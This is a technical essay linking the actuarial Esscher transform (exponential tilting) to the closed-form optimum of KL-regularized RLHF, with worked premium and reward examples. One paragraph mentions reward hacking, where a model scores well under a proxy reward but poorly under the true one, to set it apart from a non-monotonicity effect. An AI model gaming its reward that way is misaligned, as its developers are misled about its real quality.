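# Exponential tilting in insurance pricing and in KL-regularized alignment: what transfers

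## Exponential tilting in insurance and in language model training

Exponential tilting turns one probability distribution into another. It assigns each outcome a score, multiplies the outcome's probability by the exponential of a constant times that score, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This shifts probability toward higher-scoring outcomes. Actuaries call this the Esscher transform, after the Swedish actuary Fredrik Esscher, who introduced it in 1932 to estimate the chance of very large claim totals. Later actuaries used it to price risk.

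The same formula appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models to give answers that people prefer. In RLHF, the outcomes are the possible responses to a prompt, the score is a learned estimate of how much people would like each response, and the distribution is the model's own before this stage of training. Actuaries and financial mathematicians worked with tilting for decades before RLHF, and they know a good deal about how strongly to tilt and what happens when the score is wrong or extreme outcomes are too common. Whether that knowledge carries over depends on how similar the two uses are.

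### Why a premium exceeds the expected claim

An insurer that charges every customer exactly the expected claim breaks even on average and collects nothing extra to cover a bad year. A policy that is certain to pay €400 has the same expected claim as one that pays €400,000 once in a thousand cases, but no insurer with limited capital would treat them as the same risk. Tsanakas and Desli (2005) argue in *Measurement and Pricing of Risk in Insurance Markets* that the expected loss, or net premium, is inadequate as a price because it ignores both the variability of the loss and the risk aversion of whoever bears it. An insurer facing a large risk can turn it down, pass part of it to a reinsurer, or charge an additional premium, which *Risk Loads for Insurers* (1990) calls a risk load and describes as the most desirable of these options.

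Actuaries wanted a rule for setting that extra charge. Gerber (1974), in *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles*, defines a premium calculation principle as a rule that assigns a premium to any risk using only the probability distribution of the claim. One such rule sets the premium at the expected claim plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The customer may pay a different amount. Bühlmann, Delbaen and colleagues (1996), in *No-arbitrage, Change of Measure and Conditional Esscher Transforms*, describe how a car insurer starts from the net premium for a given driver, adds loadings for costs and fluctuations, and then has to adjust to what competitors charge. Tsanakas and Desli accordingly treat the actuarial premium as a benchmark for the underwriter.

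To price a policy by exponential tilting, an actuary artificially raises the probability of large claims and then takes the average claim under the new probabilities, instead of adding a margin to the expected claim.

### The operation, with a worked example

Let X be the claim and f its probability distribution, the base distribution. For a number h, the moment generating function M(h) is the average of exp(hX) under the base distribution. The tilted distribution is

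f_h(x) = exp(hx) f(x) / M(h).

The number h is the tilting strength. A positive h shifts probability toward large claims, a negative h shifts it toward small ones, and h = 0 leaves the distribution unchanged. The score in the exponent can be any number assigned to each outcome, not just the claim. The only requirement is that M(h) be finite. For some heavy-tailed claims, M(h) is infinite at every positive h, so the tilted distribution does not exist for those values. Gerber calls a risk with an infinite premium "uninsurable".

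Suppose a policy pays nothing with probability 0.7, €1,000 with probability 0.2 and €2,000 with probability 0.1. If we measure claims in thousands of euros and set h = ln 2 (about 0.693), each additional €1,000 doubles a claim's weight.

| Claim (€ thousand) | Base probability | Multiplier exp(hx) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.267 |
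| 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.267 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The products sum to 1.5, which is M(h), and dividing each product by 1.5 gives the last column. The expected claim is €400. The average claim under the tilted distribution, which actuaries call the Esscher premium, is €800. A related price, the exponential premium, is (1/h) ln M(h) = ln 1.5 / ln 2 = 0.585, or about €585. Both premiums exceed the expected claim, for reasons the next section explains.

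Tilting multiplies the odds between any two outcomes by exp(h times the difference in their scores), whatever the other outcomes are. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes nothing. An outcome with probability zero stays at zero. The strengths of successive tilts add, so a tilt of strength 0.3 followed by one of strength 0.2 is a tilt of strength 0.5. The value of h depends on the units of the score, so a strength of 0.693 per thousand euros is 0.000693 per euro.

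To say how far a tilt has moved a distribution, both fields use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions Q and P,

KL(Q‖P) = the average, under Q, of ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q) generally differ. In the example, the divergence of the tilted distribution from the base distribution is 0.149.

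### From claim totals to option prices

Esscher developed exponential tilting for collective risk theory, not for setting premiums. This branch of actuarial mathematics studies an insurer's whole portfolio rather than its separate policies. According to *Collective Risk Theory and Its Application* (1962), its two main problems are finding the distribution of total claims and the probability that the insurer's reserve runs out. Both depend on the far tail, where the standard approximations are weakest. The Edgeworth expansion, which corrects the normal curve for skewness and higher moments, is accurate near the mean but poor far from it. As Kremer (1982) explains in *A Characterization of the Esscher-Transformation*, Esscher got around this by tilting the distribution until its mean equals the large total in question, applying the expansion there, and then undoing the tilt by multiplying by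 M(h) exp(−hx).

Tilting makes the normal approximation more accurate for totals far from the mean. A hundred independent policies like the one above have an expected total of €40,000, and €80,000 is six standard deviations higher. Applied directly, the normal approximation gives a probability of about one in a billion that the total reaches €80,000. With h = ln 2, each policy has a tilted mean of €800, so the tilted total is centred on €80,000, where the normal approximation works well. Reversing the tilt then gives a probability of about three in a hundred million, some thirty times higher.

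Esscher spent most of his career in life insurance and was chief actuary of Skandia from 1928 to 1959. Philipson's *In Memoriam Fredrik Esscher* (1967) records that he introduced the method for the Poisson process in 1932 and extended it to general distributions in 1963. He and Harald Bohman then compared it with calculations of known precision and found excellent agreement over a large range, but none of this work gave a reason to charge a tilted average as a price.

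Bühlmann (1980), in *An Economic Premium Principle*, supplied one. He objected that a premium calculation principle makes the price depend only on the risk, whereas in economics a price also depends on the market. He therefore modelled a market of n agents, who may be buyers of insurance, insurers or reinsurers. Agent i has initial wealth w_i, faces a random loss X_i, and buys from the others a random payment Y_i, which may be negative. One price function φ applies to everyone, so a payment Y costs the average of φY. All agents use the same probabilities, take prices as fixed and trade without costs, and the payments cancel out across agents in every state of the world. Each agent maximizes expected utility, with the exponential utility function u_i(x) = (1 − exp(−α_i x))/α_i, where α_i measures risk aversion.

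The derivation then takes four steps.

1. At an agent's optimum, marginal utility in each state is proportional to the price of money in that state. With exponential utility this means exp(−α_i(w_i − X_i + Y_i)) = C_i φ, where the constant C_i absorbs what the agent paid.
2. Taking logarithms gives X_i − Y_i = (1/α_i) ln φ + a constant.
3. Summing over all agents removes the payments Y_i, because they cancel. What remains is Z = (1/α) ln φ + a constant, where Z is the total loss in the market and 1/α is the sum of all the 1/α_i.
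4. Solving for φ, and using the fact that the price function must average to one, gives φ = exp(αZ)/E[exp(αZ)].

A claim X therefore costs E[X exp(αZ)]/E[exp(αZ)], its average under an exponential tilt of strength α. The score in this tilt is Z, the loss of the whole market, not X. A claim that tends to be large when other losses are large, such as one for earthquake damage, costs more than it would if priced from its own distribution alone. The other losses cancel from the fraction only when X is independent of them, leaving E[X exp(αX)]/E[exp(αX)]. Bühlmann proposed the name "Esscher principle" for this formula.

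Bühlmann interprets 1/α, the inverse of the tilting strength, as the risk tolerance of the whole market, which is the sum of the agents' separate tolerances. Ten identical insurers who share their risks therefore tilt a tenth as strongly as each would alone.

The strength of this justification depends on the assumptions. The exponential weights come from the exponential utility in the first step, and another utility function would have produced different weights. Bühlmann assumed that an equilibrium exists in the general case, though for exponential utility he could confirm it by calculating one explicitly. Tsanakas and Desli object to equilibrium models of this kind because they require too much information about every participant's preferences and risks and assume perfect competition. Such models also make prices linear, so that twice the share of a risk costs exactly twice as much, while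 observed insurance prices are not linear. Bühlmann established that the tilted average is the right price in a coherent market that real insurance markets only partly resemble.

*Option Pricing by Esscher Transforms* (Gerber and Shiu, 1994) brought the transform into finance. An option is a contract whose payoff depends on the future price of an asset such as a stock. Gerber and Shiu wrote the stock price as S(0)exp(X(t)), where X(t) is a random process whose changes over equal periods are independent and follow the same distribution, and tilted that process with X as the score. They set h to the one value that makes the stock's expected growth under the tilted distribution equal to the riskless interest rate, rather than choosing it to express caution. Under that distribution, today's stock price is the discounted average of its future price, and the price of any option on the stock is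 its average discounted payoff.

When log-returns are normal with mean μ and variance σ² per year, a tilt moves the mean to μ + hσ² and leaves the variance unchanged. Setting h as described eliminates μ and gives the Black–Scholes formula, the classic formula for option prices. If the stock's expected growth is 8% a year, its volatility 20% and the riskless rate 3%, the required h is (0.03 − 0.08)/0.04 = −1.25. It is negative because the score is now a return, which investors want to be high, and the tilt again shifts probability toward bad outcomes.

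In the Black–Scholes setting, only one pricing distribution rules out riskless profit, and the Esscher transform gives that distribution. Insurance claims arrive in jumps that no trading strategy can fully offset, and Bühlmann and colleagues point out that infinitely many pricing distributions are then usually possible. Choosing among them requires a view on risk, and the Esscher transform is one candidate. Gerber and Shiu defended it as general, transparent and unambiguous, but these qualities make it convenient more than they show it is correct. The transform is still widely used to study insurers' ruin, where *A characterization of ruin-inducing probability measures in a renewal risk model* (2026) treats it as one member of a larger family of changes of distribution.

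### How RLHF leads to the same formula

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and this distribution is called its policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides RLHF into reward modelling and fine-tuning. In reward modelling, human annotators choose which of two responses to a prompt they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))), where r is the reward. In fine-tuning, they adjust the language model to raise its average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) credits Christiano and colleagues (2017) with the scheme and Ouyang and colleagues (2022)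 with adapting it.

The reference policy is usually the same model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this policy is fluent and tends to follow instructions, and β sets how strongly moving away from it is penalized. The penalty matters because r is only a learned proxy for the true reward, which is the quality the developers want. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest average reward would put all its probability on whichever response the reward model scores highest.

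For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the policy under training, π_ref the reference policy and E_π the average over responses drawn from π. The best possible policy has a closed form, which takes only a few lines to prove. Define

π_h(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln Z + β ln(π_h(y)/π_ref(y)). Put this in place of r in the objective. The π_ref terms cancel, and

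J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_h).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_h and negative for every other policy. So π_h is the unique optimum, and the objective's maximum value is β ln Z. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) give essentially this proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, but they write the tilting strength as β instead of 1/β. The optimal policy is an exponential tilt of the reference policy, with the reward as score and strength h = 1/β. A smaller β penalizes departures from the reference policy less, so the tilt is stronger.

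The identity also shows that any policy falls short of the best value by β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy, a result that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states in its own notation. That paper has to assume that Z is finite. Dandapanthula and colleagues avoid needing this assumption by considering only responses of bounded length over a finite vocabulary, for which Z is always finite.

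To reuse the earlier numbers, suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 1/ln 2, about 1.44. The optimal policy has the tilted probabilities from the table. Its average reward is 0.8 and its KL penalty is 1.44 × 0.149 = 0.215, so the objective is 0.585, equal to the exponential premium. Keeping the reference policy gives an objective of 0.4. Always choosing the highest-reward response gives a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 3.32, for an objective of −1.32.

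In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers the first to the second. At β = 1, tilting therefore multiplies the model's relative odds of producing the two responses by those preference odds. The comparisons determine only differences in reward for a given prompt, not its overall level, but the level does not affect the tilted distribution because a constant added to every score cancels.

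The exact tilt described above is the target of training, which training may only approximate. Dandapanthula and colleagues call it a "simplifying assumption" that post-training ends at the exact tilt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO, a widely used training algorithm, as one approximate optimizer for the objective. Some machine learning research makes the actuarial connection explicit. In *Discrete Tilt Matching*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in any order instead of left to right, and identify their central reweighting step as a case of the classical Esscher transform. Reweighting in one large step gives unstable estimates, so they raise the tilting strength in small increments, which add up to the full tilt.

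Best-of-n is a simpler way to favour high-scoring responses and needs no further training of the language model. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 2, the three responses in the example have probabilities 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19, for an average reward of 0.70. This is not an exponential tilt, which would raise the odds by the same factor with each extra point of reward. Best-of-2 more than doubles the odds for the first point and raises them by about a fifth for the second. The two methods can still behave similarly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-n with an approximate tilt, made by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. The relation between the reward reached and the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model kept the same form.

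### What Kremer proved

Actuaries had the link between tilting and KL divergence on record long before RLHF. Kremer's note, in volume 13 of the ASTIN Bulletin, set out to show why Esscher's transformation is a natural one, since at first sight it "looks a little bit artificial". Kremer considers a claim total with a bounded range and distribution F, and a target x above its mean. Let h be the strength at which the tilted distribution F_h has mean x. The theorem states that, among all distributions with mean x, F_h has the smallest KL divergence from F. The proof covers distributions with a mean above x as well. Kremer also gives the size of the smallest divergence:

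KL(F_h‖F) = h × (x − the exponential premium of F).

In the example this is 0.693 × (0.8 − 0.585) = 0.149, as before. An actuary who doubled the probabilities of both claims, to 0.4 and 0.2, would also get an average of €800, but with a divergence of 0.192.

Kremer takes the target mean x as given and does not say which x an insurer should want, so the result does not by itself justify charging the Esscher premium. The conclusion also depends on measuring distance by KL divergence with the new distribution as the first argument, and on constraining only the mean. Kremer describes the theorem as a slightly modified version of one in Solomon Kullback's 1959 book on information theory.

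RLHF uses the two distributions in the same order as Kremer, since its penalty is also the divergence of the new distribution from the old. Kremer minimizes the divergence for a fixed average score, while RLHF fixes the penalty coefficient β and leaves the average score free to vary. Both procedures select from the same family of tilted distributions, as does maximizing the average reward under a KL budget, which is a cap on the total divergence.

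### The terms side by side

| In the formula | Insurance | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | Claims distribution | Reference policy |
| Score | Size of the claim, or total market loss in Bühlmann's model | Proxy reward |
| Tilting strength h | Risk aversion, the market's α in Bühlmann's model | 1/β, where β is the KL coefficient |
| Average of exp(h × score) under the base distribution | Moment generating function M(h) | Normalizing constant Z |
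| Average score after tilting | Esscher premium | Average proxy reward of the optimal policy |
| (1/h) × logarithm of that constant | Exponential premium | Best value of the objective, β ln Z |
| KL divergence from the base distribution | Kremer's minimum for a given mean | What the penalty charges for, or a KL budget caps |

Insurance pricing and RLHF differ mainly in how they use the tilted distribution. An insurer tilts toward bad outcomes only to set a cautious price, and claims still arrive with their original frequencies. RLHF tilts toward high scores to choose behaviour, so users receive responses drawn from the tilted distribution itself. If an actuary's score is wrong, the insurer charges the wrong amount for the same claims, while a wrong reward changes which responses the model gives.

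## The tilted average and the exponential premium

The same tilt gives two premiums for an insurance policy. In the worked example, where the policy pays €0, €1,000 or €2,000, the Esscher premium was €800 and the exponential premium about €585. In RLHF, the same calculation gives the optimal policy's average reward and the maximum value of the training objective. The two numbers usually rise and fall together, but raising the losses in an insurance policy can lower its Esscher premium, just as raising the scores of some responses can lead to a model with a lower average reward.

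### One function behind both premiums

Let K(h) = ln M(h), the logarithm of the moment generating function. Its derivative is

K′(h) = M′(h)/M(h) = E[X exp(hX)] / E[exp(hX)],

the average of X under the tilted distribution. So the Esscher premium is K′(h), while the exponential premium is K(h)/h by definition. To find the gap between them, take the logarithm of f_h(x)/f(x), which is hx − K(h), and average it under the tilted distribution. This average is the KL divergence, which proves the formula given earlier for the smallest divergence:

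KL = hK′(h) − K(h), and therefore K′(h) − K(h)/h = KL/h.

In the example, the Esscher premium is €215 higher than the exponential premium. In RLHF, the gap is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The Esscher premium corresponds to the reward alone, and the exponential premium corresponds to the reward minus that penalty.

The second derivative K″(h) is the variance of X under the tilted distribution. The Esscher premium equals the expected claim at h = 0 and rises with h because this variance is never negative. Since K(0) = 0, the exponential premium K(h)/h is the average of the Esscher premiums over tilts from 0 to h, so it lies between the expected claim and the Esscher premium at h. For small h, the Esscher premium is about E[X] + h Var(X) and the exponential premium is about E[X] + (h/2) Var(X). A weak tilt in RLHF therefore raises the average reward by about h times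 the variance of the rewards, and the KL penalty offsets about half of that gain.

Gerber used these relations in 1974 to prove that the exponential premium P(h) rises with h. His proof uses the quantity h²P′(h), which equals the KL divergence, though he did not identify it as such. He showed that its derivative is h times the tilted variance. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves the same formula for tilted policies in reinforcement learning. Such repetition is common in this subject. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) remarks that research on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered results already known in control theory and reinforcement learning.

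### What actuaries ask of a premium

A premium should never be less than the expected claim. Actuaries call a rule that meets this requirement non-negatively loaded, and *Log-supermodularity of weight functions and the loading monotonicity of weighted insurance premiums* (2010) describes the expected claim as the minimum an insurer needs to have a chance of staying solvent. The Esscher and exponential premiums both meet the requirement. Hürlimann (1998), in *On Stop-Loss Order and the Distortion Pricing Principle*, also asks that a premium never exceed the largest possible claim. The Esscher premium is an average of possible claims and the exponential premium is no larger, so both comply. Some simpler rules do not, such as the expected claim plus a multiple of the variance, which Gerber pointed out can exceed every possible claim.

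Additivity requires that two independent risks cost the same together as separately. The moment generating function of a sum of independent risks is the product of theirs, so its logarithm K is the sum of their K functions, and both premiums are additive. Denuit (1999) explains in *The Exponential Premium Calculation Principle Revisited* that the exponential premium is also the price at which an insurer with exponential utility is indifferent between refusing the risk and accepting it. Gerber proved that such indifference prices are additive only when the insurer's utility is linear or exponential.

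Neither premium scales in proportion to the loss. Doubling every claim in the example raises the Esscher premium from €800 to €2,581 and the exponential premium from €585 to €1,632. Reich (1984) proved in *Homogeneous Premium Calculation Principles* that if the Esscher premium scales proportionally for even one two-valued risk and one factor other than 1, then h must be zero. Actuaries disagree about whether this is a fault. Hürlimann lists proportional scaling as a reasonable requirement, but Tsanakas and Desli report the objection that a premium that scales this way ignores the danger of a loss too large for the insurer to pay. In RLHF, doubling every reward at a fixed β doubles the tilting strength. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that developers commonly normalize rewards to account for such differences in scale.

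The last requirement is monotonicity, which means that a risk that always costs at least as much as another should not have a lower premium. Tsanakas and Desli set out two competing lists of properties, and monotonicity is on both. The list that includes scaling leads to rank-based premiums, which weight a loss by its position among the possible losses. The other list replaces scaling with additivity for independent risks. Only the exponential premium, whose limit at h = 0 is the expected claim, satisfies every property on that list.

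| Property | Esscher premium | Exponential premium |
|---|---|---|
| At least the expected claim | Yes | Yes |
| At most the largest claim | Yes | Yes |
| A certain extra cost adds exactly that amount | Yes | Yes |
| Additive for independent risks | Yes | Yes |
| Scales with the loss | Only at h = 0 | Only at h = 0 |
| Monotone | No | Yes |

### How larger losses can lower the Esscher premium

Suppose h = 1 and a risk produces a loss of 0 or 4 with equal probability. The weights are 1 and exp(4) = 54.6, so the tilted distribution gives the larger loss a probability of 98.2%, and the Esscher premium is 3.93. If the smaller loss rises from 0 to 3, its weight grows from 1 to 20.1 and its tilted probability from 1.8% to 26.9%. The premium falls to 3.73 because the smaller loss is still below the average but now has much more weight. Adding a further 0.1 to both losses makes each one strictly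 larger than in the original risk, yet the premium is only 3.83, still below the original 3.93. The exponential premium rises from 3.325 to 3.620 when the smaller loss goes from 0 to 3.

Differentiation shows exactly when this happens. Let q_i be the tilted probability of outcome i, x_i its loss and P the Esscher premium. If x_i rises slightly, the Esscher premium changes at the rate

q_i × [1 + h(x_i − P)],

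while the exponential premium changes at the rate q_i, which cannot be negative. The Esscher premium therefore falls whenever an actuary raises a loss that lies more than 1/h below it. In the example it falls until the smaller loss reaches about 2.72, where the premium is 3.72, and rises after that.

Gerber (1981) published an example of the flaw, communicated by De Vylder, in *The Esscher Premium Principle*. Losses of 0, z and 1 are equally likely, and raising z from zero lowers the premium if h is above about 1.46. Gerber called it "highly desirable" that the premium should increase with z. van Heerwaarden, Kaas and Goovaerts (1989) then examined which orderings of risks the premium preserves, in *Properties of the Esscher premium calculation principle*. Kamps (1998), in *On a class of premium principles including the Esscher principle*, found that it preserves the likelihood ratio order.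 In this order, the second risk ranks higher if the probability of each loss under it, divided by the probability under the first, rises with the size of the loss. Tilting multiplies both probabilities by the same exp(hx), apart from constants, so the ratio still rises and the second risk keeps the higher average. The pair above does not satisfy this condition, because a loss of 3 is possible only under the second risk, while a loss of 4 is equally likely under both.

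Bühlmann's equilibrium price avoids the problem as long as the market's total loss stays fixed, because its weights then do not depend on the claim being priced.

In reinforcement learning, the flaw can prevent an algorithm from settling on an answer. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) compared two ways of summarizing the values of the available actions: the Boltzmann operator, which is the Esscher premium with a uniform base distribution, and mellowmax, which is the corresponding exponential premium. In a decision problem with two states and two actions, a standard learning algorithm that used the Boltzmann operator at strength 16.55 moved back and forth between two solutions and never reached stable estimates. Mellowmax guarantees a single solution because it is a non-expansion, meaning that the summary never changes by more than the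 largest change in any action's value. The Boltzmann operator lacks this property because the rates of change given above can be negative, which is also why it is not monotone. The rates always sum to one, so if one is negative, the others sum to more than one, and raising all the other values by the same small amount raises the average by more than that amount.

### A better score and a lower average reward

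Now let the two losses be rewards. A prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1. With rewards of 0 and 4, the optimal policy's average reward is 3.93. Raising the lower reward from 0 to 3 reduces that average to 3.73, but the training objective still improves, from 3.325 to 3.620. When the weaker response has a reward of 0, the optimal policy moves far from the reference policy to avoid it. When its reward is 3, the optimal policy stays closer to the reference, and the KL penalty falls by 0.49, which outweighs the 0.20 drop in average reward.

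Suppose next that two responses have true rewards of 3 and 4. The old reward model wrongly scores the weaker response 0, and a revision corrects the error, so both revised scores equal the true rewards.

| | Old reward model (0 and 4) | Revised reward model (3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the better response | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| Average reward by the model's own scores | 3.93 | 3.73 |
| Average true reward | 3.98 | 3.73 |
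| KL divergence from the reference policy | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Average true reward minus KL penalty | 3.38 | 3.62 |

The revision lowers the average reward under both the model's own scores and the true ones. A developer who judged by either average alone would choose a faulty reward model over a perfect one. Whether the revised policy is better depends on what the KL penalty is for. If departing from the reference policy does real harm, such as making answers less varied or less fluent, the last row is the right measure and the revision helps. If only the true reward matters, the old policy is better, but a smaller β corrects this. With β = 1/4, the revised scores reproduce the old policy exactly.

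This effect differs from reward hacking, which Dandapanthula and colleagues describe as a model scoring well under the proxy but poorly under the true reward. Reward hacking requires errors in the score, but the fall from 3.93 to 3.73 occurs even if the scores are perfect, for instance if 0 and 4 are the true rewards for one prompt and 3 and 4 for another. With a perfect score, K′(h) never falls as h rises, so a stronger tilt cannot lower the true reward. If the true reward rises and then falls during a single training run, the likely causes are an error in the score or training that strays from the exact tilt. The lack of monotonicity appears only when a developer compares two sets of scores.

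### Comparing two reward models

Developers often judge a reward model by the policy it trains. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trained a policy on each learned reward, then averaged the scores that a stronger "gold" reward model gave its responses to 500 held-out prompts. *EnGRICH* (2026) compared four training conditions that differed only in the reward model, also using evaluators independent of the reward models. An independent evaluator is necessary because two reward models' own averages are in different units. However, it does not remove the effect in the table, where the average true reward also falls. Policies trained with identical settings can still move different distances from the reference policy, and the faulty model in the example wins because its policy moves further.

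A fairer test compares average true rewards at the same KL divergence. The exact tilt on the true reward maximizes the average true reward minus the KL penalty, so no other policy with the same divergence can have a higher average. A perfect reward model therefore cannot do worse than a faulty one in this comparison. Normalizing the rewards instead works for two responses, because scores of 0 and 4 become identical to scores of 3 and 4 once they have the same mean and spread, but it can fail for three. Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the faulty model scores the middle one 0 instead of 0.5. If both models' scores are standardized under the reference policy and the tilting strength is 2 per standard deviation, the faulty model still gives the higher average true reward, 0.979 against 0.954.

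Checking which response each reward model prefers would not detect the difference either, because both models in the table rank the two responses correctly and so have perfect accuracy. Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives likely responses nearly equal scores. The revision in the table cuts the variance of the rewards under the reference policy from 4 to 0.25, so slow training could add to the better model's apparent disadvantage. Their result concerns training speed, whereas the fall to 3.73 remains after training reaches its optimum.

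Best-of-n behaves differently because it uses only the ranking. The highest of n scores cannot fall when one of the scores rises, and the change from 0 to 3 would not affect its choices. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), an accuracy-based benchmark, strongly predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-n. The paper reports that performance in RLHF also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model lineage. A developer who tests a revision with best-of-n can therefore miss changes that matter in RLHF.

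It is possible to estimate the effect of a revision before training. If a revision changes the rewards by a small amount Δr, the average reward of the optimal policy changes by approximately

E[Δr] + h Cov(r, Δr),

with both terms taken under the current tilted policy. The first term is the direct gain from higher scores. The second is the effect of the policy shifting its probabilities, and it is negative when the revision mainly raises low-scoring responses. For the change from 0 to 3, which is not small, the formula predicts a fall of 0.16, against an actual fall of 0.20.

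*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) gives a practical method based on the same kind of covariance. A developer samples about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy and scores them with the original and edited reward models. The developer then calculates the covariance between the change in score and each behaviour, such as length, among responses to the same prompt. The sign of the covariance predicts whether training will increase or reduce the behaviour. Predicting the size of the change requires a coefficient fitted to an earlier revision in the same training pipeline. The developer also tracks the KL divergence during training and repeats the calculation at a later checkpoint, because the covariance can switch sign as the policy changes.

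## How strong a tilt to apply

After choosing a score, an actuary or a developer still has to choose the tilting strength h. Actuaries have derived it from an insurer's reserves or from market prices. Developers of language models usually try several values of the KL coefficient β = 1/h and keep the one that works best. Both need to know how far a given h moves the distribution, which is easiest to calculate when the score is normally distributed.

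### The normal case

Suppose the score has mean μ and variance σ² under the base distribution. Multiplying the normal density by exp(hx) adds hx to its exponent, and completing the square gives

hx − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) = −(x − μ − hσ²)²/(2σ²) + hμ + h²σ²/2.

Tilting a normal distribution by e^{hx} shifts its mean from μ to μ + hσ² and leaves its variance σ² unchanged. The logarithm of its moment generating function is K(h) = μh + h²σ²/2, so the formula KL = hK′(h) − K(h) gives a divergence of h²σ²/2.

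Doubling h doubles the gain in average score but quadruples the KL divergence. Let K now stand for a fixed limit on the KL divergence, not the function K(h). The largest tilt within that limit is h = √(2K)/σ, which raises the average score by σ√(2K). A limit of 0.5 allows a gain of one standard deviation, a limit of 2 allows two, and a limit of 8 allows four.

For any score, normal or not, raising the average score by one more point increases the KL divergence by h units at the margin. This follows from the derivatives in the previous section, since a small rise in h raises the KL divergence h times as much as it raises the average. In RLHF, β is therefore the rate at which average reward rises with further KL at the optimal policy. With β = 0.1, that rate has fallen to 0.1 points of reward per unit of KL.

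With a normal score, no policy within a KL budget of K can gain more than σ√(2K). Any policy's average reward minus KL/h is at most the exponential premium, which here is μ + hσ²/2, so a policy within the budget gains at most K/h + hσ²/2 for every h. This bound is smallest at h = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the same bound for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose log moment generating function is at most hμ + h²σ²/2 at every h. Rewards between −b and b are sub-Gaussian with σ = b, but most reward models have no built-in limits on their output.

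For sub-Gaussian rewards, σ describes the tails and can exceed the standard deviation. In the three-response example, the standard deviation is 0.663 and the KL divergence is 0.149, so the normal formula gives a gain of 0.362. The actual gain is 0.4, because the reward of 2 is more likely than under a normal curve. Mroueh concludes that the √K growth depends only on the tails of the reward under the reference policy, and that a better training algorithm cannot improve on it. Fatter tails can allow faster growth, but they also bring the problems covered in the next section.

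### Why β needs units

How far training moves the model depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on β, since doubling every reward doubles the tilt. The meaningful quantity is therefore hσ, the number of standard deviations by which the average moves. With β = 0.1 and rewards whose standard deviation is 0.05, the average moves by half a standard deviation and the KL divergence is 0.125. With the same β and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average moves by five standard deviations and the KL divergence is 12.5.

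The same β can also have very different effects on different prompts. Mroueh notes that limiting the KL divergence averaged over prompts leads to an exponential tilt with the same strength on every prompt. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, a strength of 1 produces a KL divergence of 0.5 on the first and 4.5 on the second. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators on rewards standardized within each prompt by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts rewards on a common scale and evens out the KL divergence across prompts, but it also tilts a prompt whose responses are all about equally good as strongly as one whose responses vary widely in quality.

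### Is a small h harmless?

Two actuaries argued about this in the ASTIN Bulletin in 1981. In *The Esscher Premium Principle: A Criticism*, Zehnwirth (1981) first treated the Esscher premium as a forecast, the value a that minimizes the average of (Y − a)² exp(hY), where Y is the coming claim. He called this loss function nonsensical for estimation. Forecasting 110 for a claim of 100 and forecasting 11 for a claim of 1 are both errors of 10, but the loss function weights the first exp(99h) times as heavily, although it is much smaller relative to the claim.

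Zehnwirth then argued that the Esscher premium adds little to what actuaries already had. Gerber had shown in 1980 that, under some regularity conditions, the Esscher forecast approaches the ordinary least-squares forecast as h goes to zero. In some standard models, the least-squares forecast is the credibility premium, a weighted average of a policyholder's own claims record and the average for the whole group. Since insurers would in practice choose an h close to zero, Zehnwirth concluded that the Esscher premium differs only slightly from the credibility premium.

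Gerber replied in the same volume, in the note that contains De Vylder's example. He first corrected Zehnwirth's algebra. Zehnwirth had treated h as the loading, but the loading is the premium minus the expected claim. Zehnwirth had also written the effect of h as a term that vanishes faster than h, but the loading for small h is about h times the variance. (Gerber printed the coefficient as h/2, which is the coefficient for the exponential premium, but his argument does not depend on it.) Gerber's main objection was that the premium does not approach the expected claim at the same rate for all risks, so however small h is, some risk has a substantial loading.

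Two policies, each with an expected claim of €400, illustrate this when h is 0.00001 per euro. The first pays €0, €1,000 or €2,000, and its loading is about €4.40, or 1%. The second pays €400,000 once in a thousand cases. The tilt multiplies the weight of that claim by exp(4), or about 55, which raises the premium to about €20,700.

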